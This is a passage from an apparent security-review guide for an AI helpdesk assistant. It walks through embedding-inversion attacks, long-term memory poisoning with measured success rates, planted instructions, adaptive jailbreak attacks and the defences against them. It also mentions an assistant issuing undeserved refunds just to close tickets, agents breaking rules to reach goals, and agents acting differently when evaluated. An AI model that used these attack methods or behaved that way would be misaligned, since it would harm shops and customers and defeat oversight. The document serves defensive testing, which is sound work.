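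The invented helpdesk could have a less noticeable version of this problem if its instructions tell the assistant to resolve each ticket in one reply. A refund ends a conversation faster than asking a customer to wait two more days, so the assistant may issue refunds for parcels that are only late. Each payment is within the limits and goes to the right card, and the customer is unlikely to complain. The team would notice only by comparing the assistant's refund rate with that of employees who handled similar tickets.

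The team can also estimate the error rate before version 2 goes live, because employees already correct version 1's drafts. If a careful check of 1,000 drafts finds five serious errors, the estimate is 0.5%. But with so few errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16% to 1.2%, or roughly 19 to 140 bad replies a month. Version 2 would also use orders and old emails, so its drafts could contain errors that version 1 can't make.

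### Dividing the 12,000 tickets

With the grades and the fixed action list, the team can divide the tickets that version 2 was supposed to handle without staff. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Kind of ticket | Tickets a month | Who or what writes the reply | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is my parcel? | 5,000 | Code fills in a prepared reply | Short delay |
| General questions | 4,000 | The model, using only help articles | Two-hour delay |
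| Refunds within the limits | 1,500 | Code fills in a prepared reply | One-day delay for payment and reply |
| Everything else | 1,500 | The model, using orders and old emails | An employee's approval |

Employees now approve 1,500 replies a month instead of 12,000. If they spend two minutes on each, four times as long as before, the work takes 50 hours, half the original time. If half of the 60 expected errors are in this group, one reply in 50 is bad instead of one in 200, so employees have more reason to pay attention. The other 30 errors may still go out, but most will be misstated returns periods or undeserved refunds, which the shop can correct or afford.

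The assistant should choose the ticket type only within these limits. If a stranger's email causes it to treat an unusual case as a general question, the code still gives that run no access to orders or old emails. The customer may get an unhelpful answer, but the answer can't contain another customer's address.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend increasing an agent's independence in stages and reducing it after failures. The helpdesk could start by letting the agent answer the 5,000 parcel questions at a few shops without approval, while employees still approve the other 7,000 replies. At 30 seconds each, those approvals would take about 58 hours a month.

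## Tracing what is stored, for how long, and how it is deleted

Version 1 of the invented helpdesk keeps a customer's email in the ticket and in a trace that lasts 30 days. Version 2 also puts the email in a search index and a memory store, and may send parts of it to tools. If the customer later asks the shoe shop to delete the email, an employee can remove it from the mailbox in a few seconds, but that doesn't delete the other copies. The reviewer therefore needs a list of all the copies and when each will be deleted.

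### Listing the copies

The reviewer follows one email through the system and adds a row for every place that keeps its text or anything derived from it. For version 2, with invented owners and periods, the table might look like this:

| Copy | Purpose | Owner | Readers | Retention | Deletion trigger | Proof of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source mailbox | Customer service | Shop | Shop's staff | Until the shop deletes it | Customer's request | Mail search finds nothing |
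| Text chunks | Search | Search team | Search program, administrators | As long as the email | Nightly comparison with the mailbox | Query by email number finds nothing |
| Embeddings | Search | Search team | Search program, administrators | As long as the chunks | Deletion of the chunk | Same query, after index maintenance |
| Provider's prompt cache | Speed | Model provider | Provider's systems | Up to 24 hours | Age | Provider's terms |
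| Conversation history, with replies that quote the email | Customer service | Shop | Shop's staff | Two years | Age, or the shop deletes the ticket | Ticket search finds nothing |
| Long-term memory | Recognising customers | Assistant team | Assistant | No limit | None | None |
| Tool logs | Diagnosing failed calls | Platform team | Engineers | 30 days | Age | Log search finds nothing |
| Traces | Diagnosing wrong answers | Assistant team | Engineers | 30 days | Age | Trace search finds nothing |
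| Backups | Recovery | Platform team | Two administrators | 35 days | Age | Date of the oldest backup |
| Evaluation and training sets | Testing and tuning | Developers | Developers | No limit | None | None |
| Model provider's records | Abuse monitoring | Model provider | Provider's authorised staff | Up to 30 days | Age | Contract and account settings |

The rows for the memory store and the test files have no deletion trigger, so the customer's text would stay in both indefinitely. The conversation history has a trigger, but deleting the email from the mailbox doesn't set it off, and the shop's reply may quote the whole message. Each outside tool that receives any of the text also needs a row. OpenAI, for example, warns developers that data sent to a remote tool server falls under that server's own retention policy.

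Sometimes it is best not to copy customer data at all. Developers can invent emails for their test sets instead of copying real ones. This matters even more for training sets, because nobody can remove one customer's email from a model's weights afterwards.

The team can test deletion with the marker documents described earlier. It plants a marker email, deletes it, and searches every store for the email's code once the deletion deadline has passed. This is better evidence than a log entry reporting a successful deletion job, since the job may have skipped a store that was left out of its configuration. The team can't search the model provider's systems, so for that row it has to rely on the contract.

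### Working out when the last copy is gone

Suppose the shop deletes the email on day 0, and a nightly job removes its chunks and embeddings from the index on day 1. The helpdesk provider makes a backup every day and keeps each one for 35 days. The last backup that contains a copy is made on the day that copy leaves the live system, so the copy disappears 35 days later.

| Copy | Gone from the live system | Gone from backups | Design decision that shortens this | Result |
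|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email in the mailbox | Day 0 | Day 35 | Encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and destroy the key | Unreadable on day 0 |
| Index entry | Day 1 | Day 36 | Leave the index out of backups and rebuild it from the mailbox after a failure | Gone on day 1 |
| Trace written on day 0 | Day 30 | Day 65 | Store the email's number in the trace instead of its text | No copy in the trace |
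| Memory with no expiry | Never | Never | Record the source email and delete the memory with it | Day 1, or day 36 in backups |

Destroying a key works only if the backups don't also contain it. If traces leave out the text, an engineer can see after the deletion that the assistant read an email, but not what the email said. A team that needs the text could keep traces for 7 days, so that the last copy is deleted earlier, on day 42, or leave traces out of the backups, so that it is deleted on day 30. With both changes, the last copy would be deleted on day 7.

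The one-day delay in the index can cause deleted text to be stored again. Until the nightly job has run, a search for another ticket can still retrieve the deleted email, and the system then writes its text to a new trace. If this happens on day 1, the trace lasts until day 31 and its backup until day 66. The two-stage permission check from the section on separating customers' data prevents this, because a check against the mailbox no longer shows that anyone may read the email.

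Restoring a backup can also undo a deletion. If the database fails on day 20 and an administrator restores the backup from the day before the customer's request, the email comes back. The system will again delete traces that are past their retention period, because that rule depends only on age, but it won't repeat the deletion the customer requested. The team needs to keep a list of deleted record numbers outside the backups and delete those records again after every restoration. Each number has to stay on the list for as long as any backup may contain the record.

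### Whether embeddings count as anonymous

Developers sometimes treat embeddings as anonymous and keep them after deleting the text, because a person can't make out the text from a list of 1,536 numbers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous information, but Recital 26 sets a demanding test for anonymity, which takes into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person.

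The answer is easy to find for the invented helpdesk, because its index stores each embedding next to the text and the email's number. The answer is harder to find if a design stores only embeddings, or if a thief copies only the embeddings.

According to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), Song and Raghunathan were the first to show that text could be recovered from embeddings, although they recovered only an unordered collection of words. Later attacks produced whole sentences. The best known is vec2text, which Morris and colleagues published in 2023. One model guesses the text, and the attacker computes the embedding of that guess. A second model then corrects the guess using the difference between its embedding and the stolen one. This repeats until the two embeddings stop getting closer. In its strongest setting, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

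Early attacks that reconstruct text from embeddings needed a lot of training data. *ALGEN* (2025) reports that one earlier method needed 100,000 samples and vec2text needed 1–5 million, and presents an attack that needs only a few leaked samples. The attacker trains a text generator on public data, then learns to map the victim's embeddings into the attacker's own embedding space. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes a newer method, Zero2Text, that needs no leaked samples. A language model proposes sentences, and the attacker keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the target embedding. All the reconstruction attacks the paper compares need either leaked pairs of texts and embeddings or access to the embedding model, which any paying customer has if the model is sold commercially.

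*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) reports the most recent measurements. They trained vec2text for three embedding models and tried to recover texts of 60–80 characters from their embeddings, with 800 texts per category. They counted a recovery as exact if it matched the original, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Embedding model | Health-related prompts recovered exactly | General prompts recovered exactly |
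|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base, an open model | 14.8% | 11.1% |

For the OpenAI model, training took about 62 hours on five graphics processors. A serious attacker could afford that and reuse the result against any other company that uses the same embedding model.

These figures don't apply directly to a helpdesk. The health prompts were questions people typed to a chatbot, not medical records, and many had predictable openings. A chunk of several paragraphs is probably harder to recover word for word than a single line. Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how often names or numbers came back correctly, and an address with one wrong digit may still be enough to find someone. Their numbers are lower than the 92% from 2023, but they used different texts and settings, so the gap doesn't show that newer embeddings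 are safer.

An attacker with a stolen embedding can test guesses about the original text without reconstructing it. For example, they can compute embeddings for the same sentence with a hundred different illnesses and see which comes closest. Embeddings are therefore safest with the same access rules, retention period and deletion trigger as the text. The reviewer should also ask when the database actually removes deleted embeddings, since many vector databases initially only hide them and remove them during later maintenance.

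### How memory lets an attack outlast its session

Long-term memory can carry an instruction or a false fact from an email into a session months later that otherwise contains nothing suspicious.

Suppose a shopper writes to the shoe shop in March, "As your manager agreed, I never pay for return postage." The assistant saves this as a preference. In May the shopper asks for a postage refund, and the saved preference makes the request look routine. A filter for suspicious instructions would miss the March email, just as it would miss the false returns address in the earlier example.

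*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides memory poisoning into three steps: the system writes the attacker's content to memory, a later query retrieves it, and the model acts on it. A defence can prevent the attack by stopping any one of these steps.

Early experiments gave the attacker a lot of access. AgentPoison, from 2024, assumed the attacker could reach the agent's memory directly, as Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes two later attacks that needed less access. MINJA used prompts to trick agents into saving a malicious plan, and Zombie Agents did something similar with web pages that an agent found while searching.

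Three experiments from 2026 give very different success rates, mostly because they start from different assumptions.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, used an ordinary interaction to store an instruction such as "always use this tool". They then gave the agent harmless tasks in new sessions, where it could choose between a safe and a risky version of each tool. GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the risky version in 97.2–100% of trials. The system prompt told the agents to put stored preferences ahead of default guidelines, but the rate was still at least 94.4% without that sentence. The lowest rate after adding 100 harmless memories was 91.7%.

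Dash and colleagues limited the attacker to planting content in documents, web pages and emails. They ran 3,240 test cases on two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running GPT-OSS-120B. OpenClaw stored the planted content in 34% of cases and Hermes in 67%. Once stored, the content influenced a later session in 17% of cases for OpenClaw and 65% for Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives a combined rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Because both programs used the same model, the difference must come from their designs. Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory into every new session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to search it.

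In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared five memory systems over longer periods. They planted text in a single tool result, then let the agent, which mostly ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, continue with ordinary tasks such as banking and travel booking. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal in at least one later session.

| Setting | Lowest of the five systems | Highest of the five systems |
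|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planted text | 15% | 46% |
| Text that another model had optimised for the memory system | 30% | 71% |
| Tasks of several kinds, after about 50 harmless earlier conversations | 0% | 45% |

Four of the five systems stored the ordinary planted text almost every time, so they differed mainly in how often they retrieved it. A-MEM retrieved it in 90% of later tasks and Graphiti in 33%. Most shoppers write to a shop only a few times a year, so a planted entry would compete with few others in the memory stored for each shopper. The results from tests without a long history are therefore probably the better guide for the invented helpdesk.

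A test that ends with the first session can miss most successful attacks. With the memory system Mem0 and the optimised text, the agent carried out the attack immediately in 10% of runs and in a later session in 40%.

Who is harmed depends on how the helpdesk separates its memories. If each customer has a separate memory, a dishonest customer can poison only their own, and the shop pays for the postage. But if the system identifies customers only by the sender's address, an impostor can write to another customer's memory.

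### Limiting what a memory can do

The simplest defence is to let the assistant save less. When Dash and colleagues planted false facts that looked like ordinary information, Hermes stored 64.5% of them, while OpenClaw, which has more restrictive rules for saving, stored 8.3%. The invented helpdesk could go further and save only fixed fields, such as language and shoe size, for customers whose identity it has verified. The model would propose a value, and ordinary code would check it against a list. The false claim from March could not be saved because there would be no field for free return postage. The assistant would also be unable to save some useful details, such as a customer finding one brand too narrow.

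Filtering free text works less well. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors, and the best, PromptArmor, found 84% of the attacks with recognisable commands or triggers but only 43% of those disguised as ordinary information. None of the three detectors retrained on memory attacks closed the gap without missing more attacks elsewhere. *MemPoison* (2026) likewise reports that defences that check entries before saving them are much less effective against less direct attacks. Some planted entries look harmless alone and do damage only in combination. Summarising conversations before saving them isn't enough either. In Xu and colleagues' tests, it reduced the share of instructions reaching the memory to 61–64%, but all of those still worked.

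The system should also record where each entry came from and use that origin to limit what the entry can influence. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) reports a design that labels each value with its origin when it is stored. A value from an untrusted source can't determine a consequential action, such as choosing where to send data, unless a separate step has raised its trust level. In tests across eight models and four published attacks, none of 1,152 attempts succeeded with the defence, compared with 38.2% without it, and the agents completed the same number of ordinary tasks either way. The designers ran these tests themselves, so independent replication would be useful.

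Telling the model where a memory came from is a weaker protection than using code to restrict what the memory can affect. Xu and colleagues stored system rules and user preferences separately and instructed the model to follow the rules in any conflict. The rate of wrong tool choices fell to 2.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one software framework but stayed at 100% for Gemini 2.5 Flash in another. The helpdesk's refund rule already takes its facts from the order records, so the reviewer only has to make sure that no later change lets a memory supply one of those facts.

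An expiry date limits how long a bad entry can do harm. If memories last 90 days and backups are kept for 35, the live copy disappears on day 90 and the last backup on day 125. But a session influenced by a poisoned memory can save the false claim in a new memory with a later expiry date. A derived entry should therefore inherit the earliest expiry date among its sources. Otherwise, sessions could renew the false claim every few weeks.

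For the same reason, deleting the original entry may not end an attack. In Yang and colleagues' optimised attacks on A-MEM, 63% of the sessions that retrieved planted content retrieved at least one entry that had developed from the original. Correcting the assistant in conversation didn't help either when Xu and colleagues tried it. The agents returned to the wrong tool in every trial while the entry was still retrievable.

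A rollback for the invented helpdesk could work as follows:

1. Block every memory that came from the suspicious email.
2. Find all entries from sessions that had read one of the blocked memories, block those too, and repeat until no new ones turn up.
3. Move the blocked entries to a restricted store, where investigators can read them but the assistant can't.
4. Check the refunds and replies from the affected sessions.

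This also removes some harmless entries, so a few customers will have to provide details such as their shoe size again. It is still better than restoring yesterday's copy of the whole memory store, which discards every customer's latest entries and may have been made after the attack but before anyone discovered it.

The second step depends on knowing which memories each session read. The traces record this, but they are kept for only 30 days. Suppose a poisoned memory from day 0 leads to a new one on day 20 and another on day 40, and somebody notices on day 75. By then, the traces that connect them no longer exist. Each memory should therefore include the numbers of the entries that were in the context when the assistant wrote it.

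### What the model provider keeps

The model provider receives the whole context of every call, so its retention terms apply to the email, the retrieved chunks and the memories. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud all offer some form of zero data retention, which broadly means the provider doesn't store prompts and responses after it has answered. Each has exceptions that a design can fall under without anyone noticing.

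OpenAI's terms, as of November 2026, distinguish abuse-monitoring logs from application state, which is the data a feature must store to work. Anthropic promises in *How long do you store my organization’s data?* to delete inputs and outputs within 30 days by default, but its *API and data retention*, as of September 2026, says that conversations are not retained by default except with certain models. A reviewer should plan for 30 days unless the contract gives a shorter period. The 90-day figure below for Google comes from Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, so other terms may apply to its most advanced models.

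| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default for ordinary requests | Abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days; the Responses interface also stores responses for at least 30 days unless the developer switches this off | Deletion within 30 days | Prompts logged for abuse monitoring for up to 90 days; customers with a Master Agreement are exempt |
| How to get zero retention | OpenAI must approve it | By arrangement, separately for each organisation | The customer must act in several areas |
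| Features it doesn't cover | Stored conversations, files, vector stores, batches, evaluations, fine-tuning | Files, batches (29 days), code execution (up to 30 days), the connector for outside tool servers, managed agents | Grounding with Google Search needs separate attention |
| What the provider may keep anyway | Images that may show child sexual abuse; content that the law requires it to keep | Flagged sessions for up to two years; content that the law requires it to keep | Depends on the areas the customer has dealt with |

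Google's approach requires the most work from the customer. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* requires the customer to take specific actions in each area it lists. One of these is to request an exception from prompt logging, according to *Vertex AI and zero data retention*, an earlier version of the same terms.

Features that have to keep data between calls are excluded from zero retention, and a growing assistant tends to adopt them. If the invented helpdesk uploads attachments as files, labels old tickets in overnight batches or lets the provider host the search index, each of these creates another copy of the email. OpenAI removes a vector store from its servers 30 days after the customer deletes it, so such an index could last until day 31 instead of day 1. Anthropic lets customers with zero retention use an excluded feature, but that feature's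 own retention terms then apply. Anthropic also offers a memory tool that stores its data on the customer's own servers, which avoids the problem and leaves the team to set the expiry.

Changing the model can also change the retention period. Anthropic requires 30 days of retention for Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and grants zero retention for them only by express authorisation. If a developer with zero retention switches the helpdesk to Fable 5, the request fails with a data retention error. The quickest fix is to turn on retention for that workspace, and Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a workspace* confirms that the organisation's zero retention then no longer applies there. Anthropic then keeps a copy of every customer email for 30 days. OpenAI also reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention for particular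 customers, after written notice. A change to the retention settings of the provider's account should therefore trigger a review.

### Duties to delete and duties to keep

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, people can have their personal data erased "without undue delay" in some situations, such as when the organisation no longer needs it. Under Article 12, the organisation has a month to respond, or up to three months in complicated cases. The shop makes the decisions about its customers' data and the helpdesk provider acts on the shop's behalf, so version 2 must let a shop delete everything about one customer without the provider having to search for it by hand.

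The trace in the example stays in backups until day 65, well beyond a month. The GDPR doesn't mention backups. The UK's data protection regulator, which applies a closely related law, accepts in its guidance that data may remain in a backup until the normal schedule overwrites it, as long as the organisation doesn't use it for anything else. This is another reason to keep the list of deletions and apply it after restoring a backup.

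The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data an organisation needs to meet a legal obligation or deal with legal claims. The chance that data might be useful for security in future is a much weaker reason to keep it. The team has to decide which evidence it needs and for how long, and be able to justify that period.

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires providers of high-risk systems, and the organisations that use them, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Like the Act's other high-risk duties, this one starts in December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and in August 2028 for certain regulated products. A shoe shop's helpdesk probably isn't high-risk, so its owner can't cite the Act as a reason to keep customers' emails for six months. If a tenant used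 the same product to sort job applications, a 30-day retention period for traces would be too short.

A court can suspend deletion. On 13 May 2025, in the copyright case against OpenAI by the New York Times and other publishers, a US magistrate judge ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The order covered consumer versions of ChatGPT and ordinary use of the API, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but a district judge upheld the order in June. The duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, after the parties reached an agreement that the court approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved for the case and continue preserving data from certain accounts that the publishers had identified.

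If the invented helpdesk had sent the customer's email through the API without zero retention in June 2025, OpenAI would have kept the copy for more than 30 days, and neither the shop nor the helpdesk provider could have prevented this. OpenAI's current 30-day limit allows longer retention when the law requires it. The strongest argument for zero retention and short traces is that a preservation order can't apply to data that nobody stored.

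Short traces make attacks harder to investigate, however, especially those that pass through memory and surface months later. The team can reduce the conflict by splitting each trace in two:

| Part | Contents | Retention in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Emails, retrieved text, prompts, replies | 7 days, not in backups |
| Events | Time, shop, model version, numbers of the records and memories read, tools called, amounts, results of each check | 12 months |

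An investigator can use the events to reconstruct which email led to which memory and which refund, even after the text is deleted. The events are still personal data because an order number can be traced to a customer, so the team needs a reason to keep them for twelve months and has to restrict who can read them. The team should also avoid adding a free-text field for convenience, since customers' words would soon end up in it.

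For an incident or a court order, the system needs a hold that suspends deletion of particular records, such as one shop's traces from one week. If the system can only stop all deletion at once, a dispute about a single refund will preserve the emails of customers at 400 shops. Each hold should record who ordered it, why, and the date on which someone must renew it or let deletion resume.

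## Testing the findings and recording a decision

The reviewer gives each finding a requirement, a test, an owner and a condition for release, because a developer also needs to know what to build and when the product may go live. Like an assumption in the baseline, the requirement must be specific enough that a test could show it has not been met. For example, if the finding for version 2 of the invented helpdesk is "a stranger could obtain one refund after another", the requirement could be "the payment code rejects any refund that takes the day's total above 2,000 euros".

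| Finding | Requirement | Test | Owner | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A search without a tenant could return every shop's data | The database refuses such a search | Marker documents, on every code path | Search lead | No foreign marker in any result |
| One shopper's old email could affect another's ticket | The search returns old emails only for their verified sender | Searches as other customers | Search lead | No foreign email in any result |
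| The refund cap doesn't limit the total | The payment code limits each refund, each shop and each day | Forbidden requests, some of them simultaneous | Payments lead | The code refuses all of them |
| A planted instruction could put a fraudulent link in a reply | Code removes links that aren't in the shop's help articles | Replies with foreign links | Assistant lead | No foreign link gets through |
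| A planted instruction could change a ticket's type | No type gives a run more access than its fixed limits | 300 planted emails | Assistant lead | No forbidden action, and a recorded rate of wrong types |
| Memories never expire | Each memory has an expiry date and a source email | Delete a marker email, then search the memories | Assistant lead | No trace of the marker after the deadline |

Version 2 as proposed can't meet the last condition.

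Each finding's owner is one person with the authority to delay the release. If a whole team owns a finding, each member can assume that a colleague is dealing with it. OWASP SAMM advises passing the results of threat modelling to the defect-management process, which puts them on a list that developers already work from. For a risk the team can't mitigate, Trail of Bits recommends preparing a procedure to follow if it occurs.

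### Properties a team can check exactly

Ordinary code enforces some requirements, such as "no tool call without a policy decision", regardless of what the model outputs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest making the layer that executes actions deterministic and verifiable.

A team can test this layer by replacing the language model with a small program that requests forbidden actions, such as a refund of 50.01 euros, a refund for another shop's order, or a call to a tool that has no rule. The refund rule in the section on tool permissions has five lines of conditions, each of which can be true or false. The code should pay in only one of the 2⁵ = 32 combinations. These tests take seconds, so the team can run them after every change to the code.

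The team also has to test for ways around the rule, such as simultaneous refunds or a second connection to the payment company. It can check that only the tool program holds the payment credentials. Once the system is in service, a nightly job can compare the payment company's list of refunds with the policy log. Each refund should match exactly one "allow" decision, so even one unmatched refund shows that the control has failed.

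This kind of checking gets harder as agents take on longer tasks. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that the number of possible states grows so quickly that a complete check becomes impractical. The refund rule is small enough to check completely.

### What sampling shows

The team can't check in this way whether the model ignores planted instructions, so it has to try some and count how many succeed. Suppose none succeeds in 300 independent attempts. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. This is the 95% upper bound, because any higher rate would produce at least one success in more than 95% of sets of 300 attempts.

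| Independent attempts, none successful | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

At a success rate of 1% per email, the attacker in the earlier calculation, who sends 200 emails, would still have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. For that chance to fall below 5%, the rate would have to be under about 0.026%. Showing that the rate is that low would take roughly 11,700 attempts without a success.

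The attempts also have to be independent. If the 300 attempts are 30 texts sent ten times each, and each text either always works or never works, the bound rises to 9.5%. Repeating the whole test until it passes also makes the result unreliable. A system with a true rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the 300-attempt test, but about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten runs. The team should therefore record every run, including the failed ones.

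The result also depends on what counts as a successful attack. The 0.5% that Dziemian and colleagues reported for Claude Opus 4.5 mostly excludes attacks that were visible in the model's answer. The more robust models in their competition, such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, took the harmful action in 1–3% of attempts. A shop loses the same 50 euros whether or not the reply mentions the refund, so the helpdesk's tests should count an attack as successful whenever the model takes the harmful action.

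Testers also need a way to decide whether each attempt succeeded. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 command-line tasks with 56 kinds of attack, using a language model as the judge. The judge's agreement with human verdicts was 0.53, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, and it tended to miss successful attacks. A panel of three models scored 0.92. For a helpdesk, the records of refunds and sent emails are better evidence than any judge's opinion. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also prefer such records, and warn against letting the system under test grade itself.

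A low success rate can mean that the runs ended too early. Nguyen and colleagues report their lowest rate, 3.2%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but a spending cap cut those runs short, and they warn against reading the result as robustness.

### Why the bound doesn't cover an attacker who adapts

The 1% bound applies only to attacks like those in the test. An attacker who studies each failure and rewrites the text sends different kinds of attack, so the test does not bound that attacker's success rate.

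In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. They used adaptive attacks, choosing a method likely to work against each defence, such as an automated search that improved the attack after every attempt. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. Two defences that relied on prompting let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but over 95% of the adaptive ones.

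Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker large resources, so their 95% figure is not a forecast for a helpdesk. But *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that adaptive attacks were still far more successful than fixed ones against more recent models. It also found that Fable 5's apparent strength in one type of test came largely from refusing to engage. A helpdesk assistant that refused every ticket would pass every attack test, so the team also has to measure how many ordinary tickets it resolves.

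The team can still hire testers who adapt their attacks. It should report the effort along with the result, such as "two people found no way to obtain another customer's data in five days". A percentage would suggest more precision than such a test can give. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners add that current evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real use, and that agents may behave differently during evaluation. The release condition for harms the owner can't accept even once should therefore depend on a property the team can check exactly.

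### Which tests to repeat after a change

| Change | Tests to repeat | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model or provider | All sampled attacks and a set of ordinary tickets | Resistance and refusals can both change |
| System prompt | The same | The prompt can influence every tool call |
| Tool | Exact tests of that tool; sampled attacks on every ticket type that can use it | The model reads the tool's description even if it never calls the tool |
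| Index or search settings | Marker documents; sampled attacks through planted documents | Different text reaches the model |
| Program around the model | All exact and sampled tests | The program contains the controls and affects how often attacks work |

A newer model may resist attacks better or worse than the one it replaces. Nguyen and colleagues' judge rated attacks as successful in 26.3% of runs with GPT-5 and 12.6% with the later GPT-5.4. The rate for GPT-5-Nano, the small version of GPT-5, was lower than both at 8.4%. When the researchers looked for concrete evidence of harm, such as a changed file, the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 was much smaller, from 25.8% to 19.6%. These models are no longer the newest, but teams face the same uncertainty whenever they replace a model.

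*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. Violations rose by 22.8 percentage points between two versions of Grok and by 14.9 points between two versions of GPT. For four other families, including Claude Opus, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The scenarios tested whether agents break rules to reach a goal, not whether they obey planted instructions, so for the helpdesk they are closer to the risk that the assistant issues refunds just to close tickets. The red-team study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 found that a point release (a minor update) made a model more robust against some kinds of harm and less robust against others.

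Changing only the prompt can have an even larger effect. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six models with three system prompts, of which one was neutral, one stressed safety and one encouraged tool use. Depending on the prompt, the share of cases with safe tool calls ranged from 74% to 95% for Claude and from 16% to 73% for GPT-5.2. A product manager who adds "use your tools whenever possible" may therefore invalidate much of the last test's results.

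Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the program around the model. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of task and attack that had succeeded in a simple agent program and repeated them with the same models in Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102, or 22%, succeeded again. This doesn't show that the two products are safer overall, because the researchers repeated only attacks that had worked before and so couldn't find any that work only in Claude Code or Codex CLI.

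Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an automatic gate that blocks a release if the rate of unsafe actions rises by more than two percentage points for any type of attack. Their example test budget is 100 trials per type, which is too few for that threshold. If the true rate is 5% before and after a change, two runs of 100 trials will show a rise of more than two points about one time in five. Developers would soon ignore the gate. With 1,000 trials per run, false alarms fall to about 2%.

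*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends adding every real failure and incident to the repeated tests. It also suggests stricter release rules for high-impact tools than for assistants that only read, and trying updates in "shadow" or "canary" mode first. In shadow mode, the new version processes real tickets but its output has no effect, while in canary mode it handles a small share of tickets for real. A shadow test of a new provider's model still sends customers' emails to that provider, so the helpdesk team has to settle the retention terms before the test starts.

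### Ranking the findings

A team that can't fix every flaw at once needs to decide which to fix first. For ordinary software, teams usually rank flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. The score depends on how an attacker can reach the flaw, what privileges they need, and how much they can harm confidentiality, integrity and availability.

The scores are less precise than they look. In an example from *Narratives Mislead* (2026), reading one metric differently moves the score by up to 1.4 points, which can change the severity level. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rated the same threats to language-model systems with CVSS and with an OWASP risk-rating method. Six threats were critical under the OWASP method and none were under CVSS. Many threats also got the same severity level, which doesn't help a team decide what to fix first.

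CVSS suits a single defect that an attacker can exploit more or less at will. In an assistant, the harm may come from a combination of a mailbox, a search and a mail tool that each work as designed, and an attack may succeed only one time in fifty. *SkillVetBench* (2026) used CVSS to score malicious add-ons for agents. Add-ons with prompt injection averaged 3.57. Those that exposed data averaged only 1.84, although a language model acting as judge had marked them as suspicious. Some of the low scores may be right, since the judge can make mistakes.

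OWASP is developing AIVSS, a scoring system for agents, to correct for this. The current draft, version 0.8, calculates

score = (*C* + (10 − *C*) × *F*/10 × *T*) × *M*.

*C* is the CVSS score. *F* is the sum of ten factors, such as autonomy, tools and lasting memory, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. *T* is 0.97 if a working example of the attack exists, and *M* ranges from 1 for weak mitigations to 0.67 for strong ones. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes an assistant's goal. With *C* = 2.1, *F* = 6.5 and no mitigation, the score is 2.1 + 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 7.1, which raises the finding's severity from low to high. OWASP concludes that the team should restrict the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because fixing the technical flaw would barely reduce the risk.

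This is useful for reviewing changes because the score can rise even if the flaw stays the same. Suppose a flaw in the invented helpdesk has a CVSS score of 5.3, and the reviewer sets *F* at 2 for version 1 and 5.5 for version 2. The result rises from 6.2 (medium) to 7.8 (high).

But AIVSS doesn't separate serious findings well. CVSS spreads OWASP's ten worked examples across all four severity levels, from low to critical, while AIVSS rates seven critical and three high, assuming no mitigation. OWASP tells users to treat scores within a level as equivalent, so the seven critical findings rank equally. The lower limit on *M* is another problem, because the 7.1 in the example falls only to 4.7, which is still medium, even if ordinary code closes the path completely. OWASP calls this limit provisional and expects to adjust it as organisations report results.

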